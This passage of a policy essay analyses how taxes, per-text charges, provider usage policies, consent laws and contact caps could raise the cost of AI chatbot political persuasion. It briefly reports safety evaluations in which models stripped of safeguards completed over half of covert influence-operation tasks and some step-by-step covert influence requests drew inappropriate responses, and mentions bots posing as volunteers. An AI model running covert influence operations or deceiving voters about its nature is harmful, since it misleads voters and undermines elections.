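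The most detailed of these plans is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced on August 6. Casar's office says in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that large AI companies would pay a tax on the value of the tokens they sell or on their revenue from AI products, whichever is higher. The tax would fund a new agency that creates jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) that the rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment.

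At the starting rate, the tax would add a tenth of a cent to the cost of Chen and colleagues' conversation and about 2 cents to the cost of a persuaded voter. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, told readers his company would willingly pay 10%. Even that rate would add only 10 cents per persuaded voter.

The bill taxes the higher of two amounts because companies can define the tokens they sell however they like. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar says the rule stops companies from "gaming the system" by redefining the token. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues for taxing revenue instead of tokens, because a token is an internal accounting unit and the lasting profit comes from the model and its brand. A revenue tax may be a good way to tax AI companies' profits, but it would be poorly suited to taxing persuasion, since a company that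 slants a free chatbot may earn nothing from the conversations that influence voters.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, set out how a government might collect a token tax. The tax would be a percentage added to the price of tokens at the point of sale. It would be collected in the country where the customer is, so that countries without AI companies also receive revenue. The cloud company that runs the model would check the provider's token counts against its own records. If that failed, the tax authority would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's workings directly. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the first two steps, partly because a provider can report fewer tokens than it used or hide the model's reasoning.

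They would tax only final consumption, which excludes chatbots that one business sells to another. Campaign chatbots are hard to classify under this rule because a vendor buys tokens from a model company, a campaign buys conversations from the vendor, and the voter pays nothing. A tax authority would need to treat the campaign as the final consumer, or the tax might never apply.

Governments could instead tax the number of calculations a model performs. Calculations are easier to audit, but Irwin and colleagues point out that the tax on a given piece of text would halve if a more efficient model used half as many calculations to write it. If algorithms become roughly three times as efficient each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a tax that added 37 cents to a conversation this year would add about 12 cents next year.

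*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a token tax and taxes on data centers, chips and layoffs. Ramzanali's aims include making data centers pay for the costs they impose on communities and checking concentrations of power, but none of the 34 is a charge on political persuasion. A tax on surveillance advertising is the most likely to affect it, because it would raise the price of recruiting voters through platforms such as Meta.

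### Charging for contact

The group that texted voters before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election sent about 110 texts for each reply, so an extra cent per text would have added $1.10 to the cost of each conversation. That would be a 31% increase on the $3.60 cost of a conversation by text, and would raise the cost per persuaded voter on an unfamiliar policy from $90 to $118. A tax on computing would need a rate of 2,200% to add the same $1.10, because each conversation uses 5 cents of computing.

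If the charge applied to each 160-character segment, a two-segment invitation would add $2.20 per conversation, and six long replies from the chatbot would add another 72 cents. This would discourage the long replies that persuade most, but it would also make it more expensive to answer questions that voters had chosen to ask. A charge on unsolicited texts alone would not apply to those answers.

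A campaign could avoid nearly all of a charge on texts alone by recruiting through Meta advertisements instead. The charge would add $1.10 to each conversation that starts with a text, while a conversation that starts with a Meta advertisement costs $3.68, only 8 cents more than one that starts with an untaxed text. To raise the price of attention generally, a government would have to charge for advertisements too. Chen and colleagues' unpaid advertisement reached 264 accounts for each conversation, so a charge of 0.4 cents per account would add about as much to the cost of a conversation as a charge of one cent per text.

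The charge might also leave the price of a conversation unchanged. If it takes 110 two-segment texts to get one reply, each reply costs $3.30 at 3 cents per text. Suppose a charge of one cent per text led campaigns to send a quarter fewer texts, and voters, with fewer messages to sort through, sent as many replies as before. Each reply would then take about 83 texts at 4 cents each, or $3.30 again. Voters would get fewer texts and the government would collect some revenue, but persuasion would cost the same. The charge would still be worth having because it would reduce annoyance, although it would not limit influence.

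The charge would be hardest on challengers with little money. A local candidate who texts 40,000 voters once pays $600 for short messages, and a charge of one cent per text would raise that to $1,000. If each sponsor's first 50,000 texts were exempt, this candidate would owe nothing, while the Wisconsin group would still owe about $10,500 on its 1.1 million texts.

In the United States, such an exemption could make the charge harder to defend in court. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink because it singled out the press, and because an exemption for the first $100,000 of paper and ink left only a few large papers paying. A charge on political texts that exempted small senders would look rather similar, so a charge on all bulk texts, commercial as well as political, would be safer.

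### What the model companies forbid

Companies that sell access to models can refuse all political work, while a tax could stop all of it only if the rate were intolerably high. The companies' rules on political work vary widely.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* is the strictest. It bars anyone from using OpenAI's services to produce campaign messages at scale, automate outreach, decide which voters should get which message, or run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public. The ban on individualised messages applies even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Campaigns may still use its models for internal work, such as memos, research, budgets and code, and for speeches that a person will deliver.

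All 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, according to the Washington Post in September 2026, could therefore have been following the rules.

Anthropic has moved in the other direction. Neowin reported that the company replaced its blanket bans on political content with narrower limits on deceptive or disruptive uses, after users complained that the old rules blocked legitimate research and writing. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, dates one version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* to November 12, 2026. That version prohibits automated calls or messages to voters at scale "that conceal their artificial origin", hiding who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion, and spreading false or misleading information about candidates and parties. A texting bot that told voters it was an AI, named its sponsor and kept to the truth would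 not seem to break these rules.

Anthropic's policy is in effect a disclosure rule set by a private company. The British experiment in the previous section suggests that telling people they are talking to an AI does little to reduce persuasion, so an honest campaign probably loses very little by following the rule.

The same policy covers attempts to influence what other chatbots say. Users may not misrepresent who wrote the content they plant in sources that search engines and AI systems draw on. A campaign could therefore use Claude to write detailed policy pages for its own website, but not to fill a network of supposedly independent sites with the same claims.

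Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits spam and impersonation. It also prohibits making misleading claims about democratic processes, or passing AI content off as solely human work, in order to deceive. It doesn't mention campaigning. Google says it may make exceptions where it thinks the public benefit outweighs the harm.

The table shows how the three policies would probably apply to four common uses.

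| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a speech for the candidate | Allowed | Allowed | Not prohibited |
| A bot that says it is an AI and answers voters' texts | Prohibited | Not prohibited as such | Not prohibited as such |
| A bot that poses as a volunteer | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited if the aim is to deceive |
| Choosing which voters get which message | Prohibited | Not prohibited as such, but limits on building personal profiles may apply | Not prohibited as such, if the use of personal data is lawful |

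The strictest company's rules therefore limit its own sales more than they limit persuasion. A vendor that OpenAI turns away can go to Anthropic or Google without changing much about its product, except perhaps to add a sentence saying the bot is an AI.

Enforcement is also uneven. OpenAI can restrict the accounts of users who break its rules, and Anthropic uses automated classifiers and a team of investigators to find violations. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. The legitimate prompts included requests to create campaign content, so a high score means the models will help with honest persuasion. In longer simulated conversations in which a user attempted a covert influence operation step by step, Opus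 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

Campaigns and parties can also limit their own use of AI. Axios reports that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but let them use Google's Gemini for coding, data analysis and other tasks. In the contest model, a party that restricts itself when its opponent doesn't has the same disadvantage as a side that pays more per persuaded voter.

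These policies also govern what customers do with a model, so they would not apply to a company that slanted its own chatbot. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth, and it publishes the test it uses to check. The commitment is voluntary, but outsiders can run the same test, which makes it more useful than a promise alone.

### Models that campaigns can run themselves

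Any campaign that doesn't like a provider's prices or rules can use an open-weight model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores that the best of these models was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If models' persuasiveness rises in line with those scores, a ban by every closed provider would deny campaigns only about the last three months of progress. It might deny them even less, because chatbots much weaker than today's best models beat campaign advertisements in 2025.

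Once a company has published a model's parameters, it can't withdraw the copies that people have downloaded or stop people from removing its safeguards. Anthropic tested whether its models could run an influence operation without human help. The latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks without them.

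Open-weight models also limit how much a government can add to the price of closed ones. Suppose closed models carried a 37-cent charge per conversation, and an open-weight model cost the same except for the charge. A campaign that paid for attention would switch to the open-weight model unless it was at least 9% less persuasive. A persuader who got attention for free would switch unless it was at least 88% less persuasive. The persuaders whose costs would rise by the largest percentage therefore have the strongest reason to avoid the charge.

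Casar's bill tries to cover this case by taxing the company that deploys an open-weight model, but only if the company uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A vendor that replaced paid staff with a bot might owe the tax, but a campaign that had never paid anyone to answer texts probably wouldn't.

Irwin and colleagues consider self-hosted models a central unsolved problem for a token tax, because no cloud company keeps records. They suggest research on an international registry of advanced chips and on ways for chips to report how people use them. These measures might work for the largest open-weight models, which need expensive hardware. A campaign that rented one of these models from a hosting company would also leave records there.

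Smaller models would be much harder to track. Ten thousand long conversations contain about 24 million output tokens, which a single computer could generate in five and a half days at 50 tokens per second, an assumed but modest speed. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had about two thirds of the average effect in the British experiments, and a newer model of the same size would probably do better. No plausible registry would list a volunteer's desktop computer, and only a very intrusive one could detect what that computer was generating.

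The volunteer still needs a phone company or an advertising platform to reach voters from the computer, and those companies keep records of every message they deliver.

### Asking for consent first

The United States already restricts some kinds of automated contact, much more forcefully than any of the charges above. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 requires a caller to get the recipient's consent before calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice. In February 2024, after robocalls imitating Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The Act lets recipients sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

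Without that rule, AI phone calls could be the cheapest way to start a political conversation. At the prices given earlier, an answered call costs 80 cents and ten minutes of conversation adds 14 to 50 cents, for a total of $0.94 to $1.30. If the campaign has to get consent first and does so by text at $3.30 per reply, the total rises to between $3.48 and $3.84. The rule roughly triples the cost of an AI call, even if everyone who replies agrees to one.

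It also limits the number of conversations. Calling 100 million voters once would produce about five million conversations if one in twenty answered, while texting them produces about one million. Many people would hang up on an artificial voice, so the difference may be smaller. People who agree to a call are also more likely to be supporters already, which lowers the number persuaded per conversation.

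The law restricts texts much less than calls. The FCC treats texts as calls, but a text has no voice, so the consent rule applies only if the sender uses an automatic dialling system. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that such a system must use a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns instead text people from lists of registered voters, and the AI usually takes over only after the voter has replied. The campaign can treat that reply as an invitation to continue. Campaigns that want to use AI therefore have a strong legal reason to text voters instead of calling them.

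The FCC's ruling is also less secure than it was in 2024, because the Supreme Court decided in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) that trial courts hearing cases under the Act don't have to follow the commission's interpretation. A court could decide that a live AI voice isn't "artificial" in the sense Congress meant in 1991, though that would be a strained reading.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which writes detailed rules for campaigns, bans political telemarketing at any hour and bulk instant messages to people who haven't consented. In February 2024, it added rules on AI to its standing resolution on campaign advertising. Those rules let a campaign use a chatbot to communicate with voters if it labels the chatbot as AI, but the chatbot may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person.

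An American campaign's usual method, texting a million strangers and letting a bot talk to the 1% who answer, would therefore fail in Brazil at the first step. The label alone would probably have changed little. The consent rule matters more because campaigns must find willing voters some other way, such as through advertisements or party events, which raises the attention cost.

The ban on simulating the candidate goes beyond disclosure because it applies even if voters know they are talking to a machine. Nobody seems to have measured what the ban costs a campaign. Posing as a teacher made no detectable immediate difference to how persuasive Chen and colleagues' chatbot was, which suggests that posing as someone else may add little persuasive force. But voters might be more willing to open a chat with a simulation of a famous candidate. If so, the ban would do more to raise the cost of getting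 voters' attention than to reduce the chat's persuasive effect.

### Limiting the number of contacts

A government could also limit how many automated messages or calls each sponsor makes. A contact cap has one clear advantage over a spending cap, which is that falling prices don't weaken it. If a campaign may contact N voters and a share q of them start a conversation, the number it persuades is

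N × q × E × F × D

and the cost of computing doesn't appear. In the earlier district of 40,000 voters, one text to each would still persuade only about four people, however cheap inference became. A more persuasive chatbot would still increase that number. If the effect of each conversation doubled, lawmakers would have to halve N to keep the campaign's influence the same.

Four votes would seldom decide an election, so there is little need to cap texts at current reply rates. A cap would matter more for AI calls if campaigns could make them without consent. If one in twenty voters answered each time, three calls a month to each of the 40,000 voters would produce about 6,000 conversations, and daily calls would produce about 60,000. The FCC already has such a limit for landlines, allowing a political campaign up to three artificial-voice calls in 30 days to a household that hasn't consented.

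An American court would probably treat a general cap on political messages as a limit on speech. The Supreme Court struck down spending limits in *Buckley* because they restrict how much a campaign can say, and a cap on messages does so more directly. Supporters can reply that the cap restricts a machine and leaves the campaign free to say the same things through volunteers, but that argument is weak for a candidate who has no volunteers.

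Courts have long let governments protect people from unwanted calls. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants who wanted to make automated calls to mobile phones asked the Supreme Court to strike down the ban on them. The Court instead removed an exception for collecting government debts and left the ban in place. A limit that covers all automated senders and protects each household from repeated calls therefore has a much better chance of surviving in court than one meant to keep any campaign from becoming too influential. Voters who want more contact could still opt in.

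Enforcement depends on what counts as automated. If the cap covered only texts that a machine sends, a campaign could pay someone to press a button for each one, as many texting services already do. If it covered every text that leads to a conversation with AI, the campaign could have staff write the first few replies. Counting all unsolicited bulk texts, whether a person or a machine sends them, would prevent both workarounds, but it would also restrict campaigns that use no AI.

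Sponsors could also divide their messages among several groups, each with its own allowance. British law prevents this with spending by making people who follow a shared plan share one limit, and a cap on contact would need a similar rule. The cap would at least be easier to check than a rule about content. Phone companies already record how many texts each sender submits, so a regulator could add them up without reading any, and a voter who received a fourth text after a limit of three would have the evidence on their phone. The cap would still be hard to enforce on foreign senders and encrypted messaging apps.

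The objection about incumbents is harder to answer. Voters already know their representative, and incumbents have official newsletters and press coverage that a contact cap wouldn't limit. Texts are one of the few ways an unknown candidate can reach a whole district for $600. The studies from Britain and Brazil found that tighter spending caps helped challengers, but those caps held back candidates who could afford to spend more. A contact cap also restricts a method that poor candidates can afford, so those findings may not apply to it.

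The cap's effect depends largely on whether it applies to each campaign or to each voter. In a district of 40,000 voters, a limit of 20,000 texts per campaign would prevent a challenger whom most voters had never heard of from reaching half of them. A limit of three texts per voter would let that challenger text everyone three times for $1,800, and would restrict only a richer opponent who wanted to send more.
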